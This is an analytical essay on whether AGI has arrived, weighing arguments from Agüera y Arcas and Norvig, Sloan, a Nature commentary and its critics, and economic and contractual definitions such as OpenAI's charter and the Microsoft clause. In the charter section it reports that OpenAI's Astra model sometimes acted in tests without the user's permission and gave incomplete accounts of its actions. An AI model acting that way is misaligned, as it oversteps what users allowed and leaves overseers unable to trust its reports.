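Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer. It was slow and unreliable, but programmers could give it loops and conditional instructions, so it could handle problems that its predecessors could not. By analogy, invented citations and bad arithmetic count against a model's performance, not its generality. The comparison slightly flatters the models, because Turing's universal machine had given engineers an exact idea of what generality meant for computers, and nobody has an equally exact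 idea of it for intelligence. They also describe general intelligence as continuous and better suited to a scorecard than a yes or no, which fits poorly with their claim that the models have crossed a threshold.

Marcus and Davis (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that technologies often turn out to have uses nobody planned. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency, but that doesn't make the chips AGI. This example refutes the claim that unforeseen usefulness is enough for AGI. However, a graphics chip can't mine cryptocurrency until a programmer writes the software for it, whereas a language model changes tasks on request, which is the ability that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig care about.

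Marcus and Davis also argue that if language models were AGI, everybody would use them for everything, whereas people working on robotics or planning mostly used other methods. But accountants have general intelligence and still use calculators, so the use of other methods in some fields doesn't show that language models aren't general.

Their doubt that the tasks were new is more damaging. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many law exams were in GPT-4's training data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede much of this. When a person passes a well-made law exam, we assume they can handle related questions, but training may fit a model closely to the exam's style. Invented tasks like the equiantonyms largely avoid this problem.

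### GPT-3 and the laptop from 2026

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) puts the threshold three years earlier, at OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper introduced GPT-3, then the largest model of its kind. Researchers normally retrained a language model on many examples of each new task. With GPT-3, they instead put an instruction in the prompt, sometimes with one worked example or a few dozen, followed by the question. Sloan writes that GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for them, and suggests that "This Thing Can Do It All?!" would have been a more direct title for the paper.

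"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, does not claim that the model was AGI. GPT-3 matched or beat specially trained systems on some tests, such as answering trivia questions from memory, but fell well behind on others. It did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It got about 80% of three-digit additions right, but only about a tenth of five-digit ones, though OpenAI had not built it specifically to do arithmetic. GPT-3 would attempt almost any task described in words, but it did many of them badly.

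Sloan considers this enough to call the models AGI, because the term includes "general" but not "good". He accepts that even the models of 2026 have severe limits. He says they have "immediate generality", which differs from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person who keeps working on an unfamiliar problem until they solve it. He then proposes a rule that anyone who finds themselves distinguishing kinds of generality is looking at AGI. Under this rule, raising the distinction counts as conceding the argument. But the distinction matters under Goertzel and Pennachin's 2005 definition, which required machines to learn to handle problems unknown at their creation.

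Sloan supports his date for AGI's arrival with a thought experiment. Someone appears before the researchers behind GPT-3, just after their paper is published, with a laptop connected to the models of 2026. Sloan has no doubt that the researchers would say they had done it and that this was obviously AGI. He asks why they don't say so today.

If he is right about their reaction, it would be some evidence of what the term means, since a word's meaning depends partly on what competent speakers apply it to. It would also help correct the distortion that comes from seeing the change gradually. People who met each new model a few months after the last may have raised their standard a little each time without noticing, whereas the laptop shows the whole change at once.

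But the exclamation would express surprise as well as a judgement, and surprise depends on what the observer expected, so it is not evidence of the criterion he is using. An optimist who had expected robots to be running the factories by 2026 might be disappointed by the same laptop, even if he and his delighted colleague meant the same thing by AGI. The judgement would still need to be tested, however surprised the observer was.

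The researchers had done the work at OpenAI, whose 2018 charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Someone would presumably have asked whether the models on the laptop met that standard, which a quick demonstration could not have shown. If they decided that the models fell short, they would have been applying a standard already in writing, not raising it. The same is true of any of them who think so now.

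Sloan admits that he also has a strategic reason for declaring AGI reached. He suspects that the industry likes having a goal that always requires a bit more money and electricity to reach. Congratulating it on its success would strip away this "any-minute-now millenarianism" and leave an ordinary technology, about which we could ask "what now?" In his imagined dialogue, the industry hesitates and says that it isn't really there yet. But eight months later, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. In the same year, Meta's head of AI announced that superintelligence was arriving, so the industry seems able to attach the promise of an imminent breakthrough to another word. Even if declaring AGI reached would be useful, that isn't evidence that it has been reached.

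### The argument in *Nature*

The most careful version is the *Nature* commentary that takes people as its example of general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases such as people show how much is sufficient.
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working, or superintelligence.
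3. We judge whether other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models provide as much evidence of this kind as we ask of people, and often more.
5. General intelligence explains this evidence better than any rival account.
6. So current language models have general intelligence, and AGI is here.

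The argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis of a disease from its symptoms. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates across three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in her account for the university. At the Turing-test tier, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert tier, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The commentary counts the first two tiers as met and argues that the third can't be a requirement, since hardly any humans reach it.

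The second premise rules out many bad objections. People have false memories and assert them confidently, so a model that sometimes invents facts may still be intelligent. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and we can't, but nobody considers us less intelligent for that. We would consider an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio and were nothing like us. According to Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, people often conflate general intelligence with superintelligence.

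The first premise is weaker, because the commentary defines general intelligence in two ways. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that it first describes a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later calls it anthropocentric to require a body. If human tasks are the standard, controlling a body might well be one of them. The other definition, by breadth and depth, avoids this problem because it uses people to show how much breadth is enough without requiring the same tasks. It is also easier to meet, since a model could be as broad as a person overall and still be unable to do a good part of what people can do. The conclusion may therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

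### Judging machines as we judge people

Much of the philosophers' criticism concerns the third premise. In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin denies that judging machines differently from people is a bias. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if they learned that many skilled people were making imitation apples, they would be right to look harder. Engineers trained language models on human writing until the models produced something like it, so humanlike writing is weaker evidence about a model than about a person.

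Maudlin is right about this, because fairness means weighing all the evidence by the same rules, and how a thing came about is part of the evidence. But a model's origins only reduce the weight of its answers. Salvaggio goes further and calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. That is true of tests the engineers trained for, but much less so of a problem that nobody had written down before the model was given it. *Nature*'s four commentators are also not arguing that machines have feelings. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* considers a similar objection to behavioural evidence from AI systems, and finds it strongest against the claim that behaviour alone could establish consciousness.

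Maudlin's second argument is that a look-up table like Ned Block's could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent, so intelligence can't be just a matter of behaviour. When another reader asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no.

The lookup table example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation requires only that the rival explanations be worse, and a table bigger than the visible universe is not a serious explanation of anything on a real computer. Maudlin knows that the table is impossibly large, and replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table also isn't general in the plain sense, because somebody had to put in every answer beforehand and it never does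 anything it wasn't built for.

### What the test scores show

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a reply published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object mainly to the fourth premise. They say that doing well on benchmarks, even many of them, does not entail general intelligence. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks or on similar material, and the models then do worse on real problems that differ only slightly. In medical studies they cite, models stayed accurate when researchers withheld key information, which suggests the models were not reasoning from it. The models also became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

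Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway. They take this as a sign that quite different processes can produce similar outputs. They compare the models with pigeons that learned in the 1960s to pick out photographs containing people, even ones they had never seen, without anyone concluding that pigeons can reason flexibly.

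This is good evidence against trusting scores, but weaker evidence against judging by behaviour, because the researchers found the difference between people and models by watching what each did when the evidence was poor. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject the demand that a machine must be built in a particular way. They argue that a good test should be enough, and that if the test isn't enough, someone should amend it. A reasonable amendment would be to include cases where the evidence is poor and give credit for admitting doubt.

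Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The forecast depends on assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, so it isn't independent evidence of what AI can't do.

These scores also come from different systems. GPT-4.5 provided the Turing-test result, but the olympiad gold that one reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) cites belongs to an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. Generality has to belong to one system; otherwise a collection of narrow programs would count as general too. Another reader asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, and whether GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two conversations with the same model, are one thing or two. The practical answer is to name one model, with its tools and settings, and give it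 every test. Perhaps a single model would have passed them all by early 2026, but results from different models don't show that.

Brian Leiter, who runs the blog and writes on the philosophy of law, gives an example of what a language model may miss. Law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges sometimes rule for policy or political reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions isn't exposed to those reasons. Another reader objected that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a brilliant newcomer who had only read the opinions would make the same mistake. But the newcomer could find out by spending a year at the courthouse, and whether a model can do the equivalent is a question about learning.

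### Learning from less

Joscha Bach's complaint about how much data language models need challenges the second premise, because it makes efficient learning a condition of general intelligence. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page hosted at Wellesley College and written by the parent of a four-month-old, illustrates the point by noting that the baby won't need to request large amounts of data from Wikipedia before learning to speak.

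Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year. In the Daily Nous discussion, Elisa Freschi answered that the comparison understates the difference, since an infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the data a model takes in. She thinks the infant recognizes a pattern, while the model relies on the quantity of data.

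The chess reply works if general intelligence means having a broad range of skills, because the two masters would win the same games tonight. It works less well if general intelligence includes the ability to acquire new skills. If the chess club switched to Go, we would expect the master who had learned chess in a year to do better. Defenders of the models can point to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a small new task from a few examples, but what it learns normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Which ability matters more depends partly on how we define general intelligence, and Bach's choice of definition has precedents.

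There is a similar dispute about autonomy. The commentary compares language models with the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers but only when somebody asked. Will Conner thought this reply far too short, because it is at least plausible that a general intelligence must form new goals in new situations. A reader of Leiter Reports added that nobody has specified the task in an open-ended situation, so a system that can't decide what is worth doing will just wait. This objection has some merit, but it conflates two kinds of goal. A surgeon is given the aim of saving the patient, and still has to form dozens of smaller goals during the operation. A machine that couldn't form those smaller goals would be less competent, and tests could show this, but a machine that never chose its own final purpose could be as competent as the surgeon.

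### Rival explanations

The fifth premise is that general intelligence best explains what the models do. In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that we already have a better explanation. We explain what people do by their intelligence because we don't fully know how human minds work. But engineers designed language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence, and that to establish AGI, somebody would have to show behaviour that it can't fully explain.

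No machine could pass that test. A computer's mechanism fully explains everything it does, whether or not anyone has worked out the explanation, and presumably the same is true of a brain. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which Magnus Carlsen chooses a move, he would still be good at chess. Describing the mechanism doesn't replace describing the intelligence, because the two descriptions are at different levels. Agüera y Arcas may not even see mechanism and intelligence as different things. According to Poggio Lab, which hosted a talk by him, his 2025 book argues that intelligence simply is prediction, whatever material does the predicting.

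We also know less about the mechanism than Vannacci suggests. Leon Bergen, one of the four commentators, says that we have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful". Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text doesn't explain how the model solves an unfamiliar geometry problem.

The older rival is the "stochastic parrot", the idea that models only recombine patterns from their training data. It does predict that models will fail on truly new problems, and mathematics had begun to provide a test by early 2026, when AI systems had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. However, the researchers behind one set of solutions, quoted by a reader of Leiter Reports, warned that the right expert could easily have solved those problems and that somebody probably already had. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors likewise attribute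 such results to rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. These judgements describe the systems of early 2026 and are weak evidence about later ones. It is also hard to say what counts as recombining, since most human mathematicians reuse existing techniques most of the time.

The commentary makes its own charge about moving goalposts, calling an objection dogma rather than a scientific hypothesis if it always predicts failure just beyond what machines have managed so far. This is a fair complaint about anyone who argues this way. If a sceptic says that a parrot could never solve an unpublished problem, and then dismisses a solved one as easy, it is reasonable to ask which problem would be hard enough.

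But the defenders can make their position just as hard to disprove. Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026) sets out their view that a model that fails to count the letters in a word while solving a hard engineering problem has an alien intelligence, and that calling it fake is bias. That may be right, but if people make mistakes too, and strange mistakes are merely alien, it is hard to say which failure would show that a model lacked general intelligence. The four commentators reasonably concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but a sceptic can then make the same demand of them that they make of sceptics.

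### From general intelligence to AGI

The last step of the argument goes from "current models have general intelligence" to "AGI is here". The blog post *Turing cycles* objects that the second phrase implies more than the first, because people adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI, often use it to mean superintelligence, and associate it with C-3PO from *Star Wars* and Commander Data from *Star Trek*. So the commentary distinguishes general intelligence from superintelligence but then uses a term that blurs that distinction.

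The post gets the history slightly wrong. It says that people needed the term because marketers had begun to call all machine learning AI, but neither Gubrud nor Goertzel's circle adopted it for that reason. The post is still right that a compound doesn't always mean what its parts suggest. A greenhouse, for example, is not just any green house. Anyone who reads "AGI" as "artificial", "general" and "intelligence" has to show that people used it that way.

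The plain reading of "AGI" largely matches the term's original meaning, which centered on breadth. But it leaves out the self-control and continued learning in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, and it sets no standard for how well a machine must perform. It is therefore one of several reasonable ways to make a vague term precise. The post similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

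### Who changed the criterion

Each side accuses the other of shifting the goalposts. Marcus and Davis called the 2023 article "an epic act of goal-post shifting" and reported that Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, agreed that the article had lowered the bar. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also saw "moving goalposts" in it, in their 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. The three tests described at the beginning support a milder conclusion.

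Neither Marcus nor Legg shows that Agüera y Arcas or Norvig ever said that AGI required reliability, or competence at every task. Legg's opinion shows that their standard is lower than his. They also have a reason for their standard that doesn't depend on the conclusion that AGI has arrived, since a machine that can take on tasks its designers never thought of differs from MYCIN, however well or badly it performs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had drawn much the same distinction in 2011. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that the *Nature* commentary redefines what AGI has historically meant, but the historical definitions disagreed with each other, and some required little more than breadth.

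Sloan is harder to clear of shifting the goalposts. In 2026, he dated the arrival of AGI to 2020, and he writes that he loves the idea of having crossed the threshold years ago without noticing. If the plain reading of "AGI" was always the obvious one, it is odd that so few people applied it to GPT-3 at the time. Sloan may have held that reading in 2020, but his essay gives no evidence that he did, so the third test is undecided.

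Most of the named critics have not moved the goalposts either. Maudlin rejects any criterion based on output alone, with an argument decades older than ChatGPT. Marcus and Davis wrote in October 2023 that Marcus had drawn up his criteria the year before, for the proposed bet with Musk. If so, the criteria are older than the article he used them against, and perhaps older than ChatGPT, so they are stronger evidence that he has been consistent than the 2023 date of his published definition suggests. Vannacci has also kept his criteria fixed, but no machine could meet them.

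The charge of shifting the goalposts fits someone who once said that only real intelligence could win an olympiad medal or solve an unpublished problem, and who now dismisses such results because a machine produced them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that some critics want to keep humans special or fear for their jobs, and Mikhail Belkin, who co-wrote the commentary, also thinks human exceptionalism is at stake. These motives might explain why somebody would shift the goalposts, but they don't show that any particular person did.

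A Leiter Reports reader who works on computer vision shows how to avoid the charge of shifting the goalposts. He expects language models to improve only a little and doubts that "intelligence" is a coherent idea. But he is reluctant to say that the models are definitely not intelligent, because they have already done things that, when he started in the field, he would have assumed required a human mind.

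## Whether loose usage reduces AGI to useful machines

People who say that AGI has already arrived still require generality. They accept weak performance as long as the machine takes on tasks it wasn't built for. Others use the term more loosely and call a machine AGI once it does enough useful or profitable work, even if it isn't general.

Jensen Huang came close to this on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call in August 2026, when he said that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter, and he may be right*, he wanted people to ask instead whether AI is "doing productive and useful work" and "generating profitable tokens". Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write. AI companies charge by the token, and Nvidia sells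 the chips that produce them.

The claim that AGI has been achieved "for many tasks" is odd because, if "general" is the opposite of "narrow", a machine can't be general for only some tasks. Huang probably meant that machines now do many tasks as well as people do. That is true, but it is a claim about performance level, not generality.

He didn't shift the goalposts by proposing a different question, since anyone may decide that AGI is the wrong thing to ask about. But he soon used the term again, when he responded to Astra by announcing that AGI had arrived.

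### Four kinds of economic success

Economic discussions of AGI tend to conflate four properties of a machine: being useful for many tasks, being able to replace a worker, being better than people at most paid work, and being profitable. None of these implies general intelligence, which can also exist without any of them.

Neither usefulness nor profit is sufficient for general intelligence. A spreadsheet is useful to accountants, teachers and people planning weddings. It took over work that clerks used to do by hand, and it has earned Microsoft a fortune. Yet it does nothing until somebody has worked out which calculations they want.

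A machine can be generally intelligent without being useful or profitable. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that can learn any office job as fast as a bright graduate, but the chips and electricity cost $5,000 an hour. Hardly any employer would use it, and the laboratory would lose money on it. If the cost fell to $50 an hour the following year, the machine would become useful and profitable without having learned anything new.

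Replacing workers is also different from outperforming them. TechRadar points out that a company can profit, at least for a while, by firing employees in favour of a model that is 30% as good at 10% of the price. By crude arithmetic, the company gets three times the value per dollar, though every customer gets worse service. Conversely, chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but none has taken Magnus Carlsen's job, because audiences want to watch people play.

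In the table, the last three machines are imaginary.

| Machine | Useful for many tasks | Replaces a worker | Better than people at most paid work | Profitable | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Yes | Some clerks | No | Yes | No |
| Railway ticket machine | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A separate specialist program for every job | Only as a collection | Yes | Yes, as a collection | Possibly | No |
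| A general machine with the skill of a mediocre temp | Yes | In some jobs | No | Possibly | Yes |
| A general machine that costs $5,000 an hour | Not at that price | Not at that price | Possibly | No | Yes |

None of the economic columns matches the last column. The mediocre temp matters most for the dispute because it shows that a machine could have abilities as broad as a person's and still do nearly every job worse than people do.

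### The charter, word by word

The best-known economic definition of AGI, in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People often treat it as the source of the loose usage because it mentions economic value. Taken literally, the definition is demanding, although it leaves several things unspecified.

Whether a machine outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how we measure work. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do desk jobs for $60,000. A machine that outperforms people at every desk job but can't do the manual jobs covers 40% of the workers and 57% of the wages. It therefore meets the definition if we weight work by pay, but not if we count workers. The phrase "economically valuable" is perhaps a reason to weight by pay, but the charter doesn't specify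 a measure.

The definition also needs to specify which year's work it covers. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and farm machinery now does most of that work far better than they did. Nobody concludes that the combine harvester was nearly AGI, partly because it had a driver, but also because we have today's work in mind, not the work of 1800. If "economically valuable work" means whatever employers pay people to do at the moment, the tasks it covers change as machines improve. Once machines take over a task, its price falls, people move to tasks that machines do badly, and those become the valuable work. Machines could then improve for a century without meeting the definition, even though its wording stayed the same. To prevent this, one would have to choose a year, such as 2018, and count only the jobs that existed then.

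The word "humans" is no clearer. The average person can't perform surgery, so beating them at it would mean little. It makes more sense to compare the machine with someone who does the job, but that could be an ordinary surgeon or the best one. Professionals also increasingly work with AI, so a machine on its own may have to beat a person using the same machine.

"Highly autonomous" could mean that a system can finish a long job without help, or that an employer can safely leave it alone. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had plenty of the first kind of autonomy but too little of the second. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the company put off its release in September 2026 because the model sometimes went ahead in tests without asking the user's permission and didn't always give a proper account of what it had done.

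The last difficulty is the plural "systems", which means a collection of narrow programs could qualify, as it could under Nilsson's employment test. The wording requires very high performance and long independence, which makes it harder to meet than most definitions of AGI. But it is easier to meet on generality, the property that gave the term its name, because no single machine has to be general.

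### How machines do at paid work

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of the "valuable work" part. According to Infobae, models and experienced professionals carry out the same assignments, taken from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy. A jury compares the results without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the machine wins or ties.

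OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 12.4%. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released a little over a year later, scored 47.6%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the leading models have improved since.

A figure above 50% doesn't establish that a machine can "outperform humans at most work". The score counts ties as well as wins, so 70.9% could consist of about 40% wins and 31% ties, in which case the machine did strictly better than the professional in a minority of cases. The jury can only compare work that is handed in, such as a report or a plan, so the test doesn't cover tasks like lifting a patient or mending a roof. Most importantly, somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written a complete, clear brief, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

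GDPval is stricter than the charter has to be in one respect, because it compares machines with experienced professionals rather than typical ones. It is strong evidence that machines can do a wide variety of office tasks well when people set the tasks up. That ability goes well beyond usefulness, but it doesn't meet the charter's definition of AGI.

Comparisons with humans are also becoming harder to find. In September 2026, the independent firm Artificial Analysis switched the anchor for the scale of its own version, GDPval-AA, from the human professional to an AI model. Infobae sees this as the bar beginning to change. The reason may be harmless, since comparing models with a professional they usually beat does little to rank them. The new scale can still show which model is better, but it no longer directly shows whether a model outperforms people, which is the charter's criterion.

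The evidence on autonomy comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. METR gives agents jobs in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures the length of each job by how long an expert would need. In its May 2026 results, the best agent it could measure with confidence, Claude Opus 4.6, completed jobs of about 12 hours half of the time. When METR required success four times out of five, the length fell to 70 minutes.

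The same machine can therefore work alone for a day and a half or for little more than an hour, depending on how much failure an employer will tolerate. METR's tasks are becoming too easy for newer agents, so the figures understate what the best ones can do. The figures also cover only technical work on a computer. Still, a contractor who got one in five hour-long jobs wrong would need a supervisor, and "highly autonomous" would overstate his independence.

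Infobae distinguishes three current uses of "AGI": a machine that does well-defined tasks under human supervision, one that a company can leave to work unsupervised, and superintelligence. It considers the first use defensible on the evidence of 2026 and says Greg Brockman very probably had it in mind when he spoke of the AGI era. The definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to the second.

If Brockman meant that, he used a lower standard than the one his company had published. The charter introduces its definition with the words "by which we mean", so autonomy was a necessary condition there. He would clearly have lowered the bar if he had also personally held the charter's definition and had no independent reason to relax it, but he has not said that either is true.

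### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the definition of AGI. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, traces the wording from the beginning in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for research. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison remarks that such an agreement needs something more concrete than OpenAI's charter to determine when that has happened.

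The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. That maximum was about $100 billion.

The $100 billion threshold is hopeless as a measure of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a term in a contract. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the threshold was the total of those caps. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay the investors everything it had promised them, and the lawyers called that point "AGI". The threshold also referred to what the systems were able to earn, not what they had earned, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have proved that ability without actually making $100 billion.

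Both companies had an interest in the answer. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from its obligations, and a late one, or none, suited Microsoft. In October 2025 they brought in a referee. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The stakes were by then smaller but still considerable:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company through which developers could reach OpenAI's models, would last until AGI.
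- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its licence to models and products would run until 2032 in any case, and would include models built after AGI.

A panel keeps an interested party from judging its own case, but it doesn't supply a criterion for AGI, and the announcement gave none. As late as February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement quoted by Willison that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it had not changed.

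Both were gone two months later, under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. OpenAI now pays a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it has. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel is gone too, and that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

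The Decoder, citing The Information, says that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and that Microsoft feared this would breach its existing contract with OpenAI. So the companies abandoned the definition because of an argument about cloud sales, which had little to do with intelligence, before any expert had tried to apply it to a machine.

While the term controlled large payments, the two companies could not leave it vague, so they replaced a verbal definition first with a number and then with a panel's judgment. Four months after the clause ended, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without anyone having to verify the claim. The contrast suggests that people define AGI more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. It doesn't show that Brockman would have kept quiet under the old contract, since Astra was also a much stronger model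 than those OpenAI had offered in April.

### Super Intelligence by executive order

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. A week earlier he had complained to the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reports. Hindustan Times, which printed the order's full text, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation with a public worried about jobs and electricity bills. In the order, Trump argues that today's systems do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence.

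For now, "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarizes the statute, which covers any machine that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual setting. That includes spam filters and programs that recommend films. Federal agencies are therefore to call even a spam filter by a name that researchers gave to machines far beyond the best human minds. The summary of Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the change a rebranding of AI "with an existing term of art".

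Trump's order attaches the most ambitious name in the field to one of the least demanding definitions, which could easily mislead a reader who knows only the name. This doesn't shift the goalposts in the strict sense, because the order contains no claim that a machine has passed a test for superintelligence, and it leaves the criterion for AI unchanged.

The definition may change too. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation that would define "Super Intelligence" to reflect the capabilities Trump had described. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains why this could matter more than the name. Only Congress can change the statute, but if it broadened or narrowed the definition, every law that relies on the current one could cover different products. A definition written to match the name "Super Intelligence"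 might exclude the spam filter, along with many systems that lawmakers had meant to cover.

The deadline was 28 November, and by 4 December there was no public sign of a proposal. Kratsios may still have met it, because, as Arnold & Porter had noted, the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. Trump meanwhile turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his announcement that the commission would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably need a formal process, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

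Within a day of the federal order, on 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it. Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* quotes his preamble, in which he says that renaming a thing cannot distract people from a failure to deal with its risks. The two orders require different names for the same machines.

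### Whether use can settle the meaning

Critics of loose usage are mainly worried about who gets to declare success. TechRadar complains that companies can redefine AGI to suit whatever their newest model does well, which makes it "a promotion, not a scientific standard". The complaint can be put as an argument:

1. Announcements of AGI matter to people because of what the term has meant, either broad competence or the ability to outdo people at most work.
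2. In loose usage, a machine can qualify by being useful or profitable.
3. So a company can make an announcement that is true in the loose sense, and receive the credit, or cause the alarm, that belongs to the demanding sense.

The same trick can be used to escape promises. OpenAI's 2018 charter committed the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Nobody could hold OpenAI to this if "AGI" meant whatever was convenient at the time.

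The usual defence of loose usage is that a word means what people use it to mean. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. "Atom" comes from the Greek for something that can't be cut, yet nobody objects that physicists kept the name after they learned to split atoms. On this view, if most people come to use "AGI" for very useful machines, that is what it will mean, and it will be pedantic to correct them by quoting Goertzel's book.

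Words can change meaning, and no physicist argues that atoms must be indivisible because of their name. But someone who announces AGI in the loose sense to listeners who understand the demanding sense is relying on the demanding one. The defence that the meaning has changed would work only after people had stopped using the demanding sense, and by then the announcement would no longer impress anybody.

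A single company or president can't decide how a word is used either, as the first weeks of "Super Intelligence" suggest. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cites a *Washington Post* analysis in which about one in 12 posts on AI by Republican politicians used the new term. During several hours of panels at the Federal Reserve, speakers said "AI" 141 times and the new terms 25 times. The Census Bureau did adopt "Super Intelligence" in its business survey, with a note on the old name. The share of firms that said they did not know whether they used the technology rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in one round. Confusion over the new wording is a plausible explanation, but nobody has established that it caused the rise, and the bureau regards the survey as experimental.

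A better defence is that the economic measure tracks what affects people. A paralegal who loses her job to a program is no better off because the program is narrow. A machine can also change how people work without having every human ability, as 4gravitons argued using the example of the word processor.

That is a good reason to measure paid work often, but not to call the result AGI. The machine that is 30% as good at 10% of the price could put many people out of work without being generally intelligent, and a government that waited for AGI before acting would miss those job losses. TechRadar makes the same point about cloned voices and automated scams. Researchers can report such effects directly, as a percentage of tasks or jobs, and call the largest ones transformative AI.

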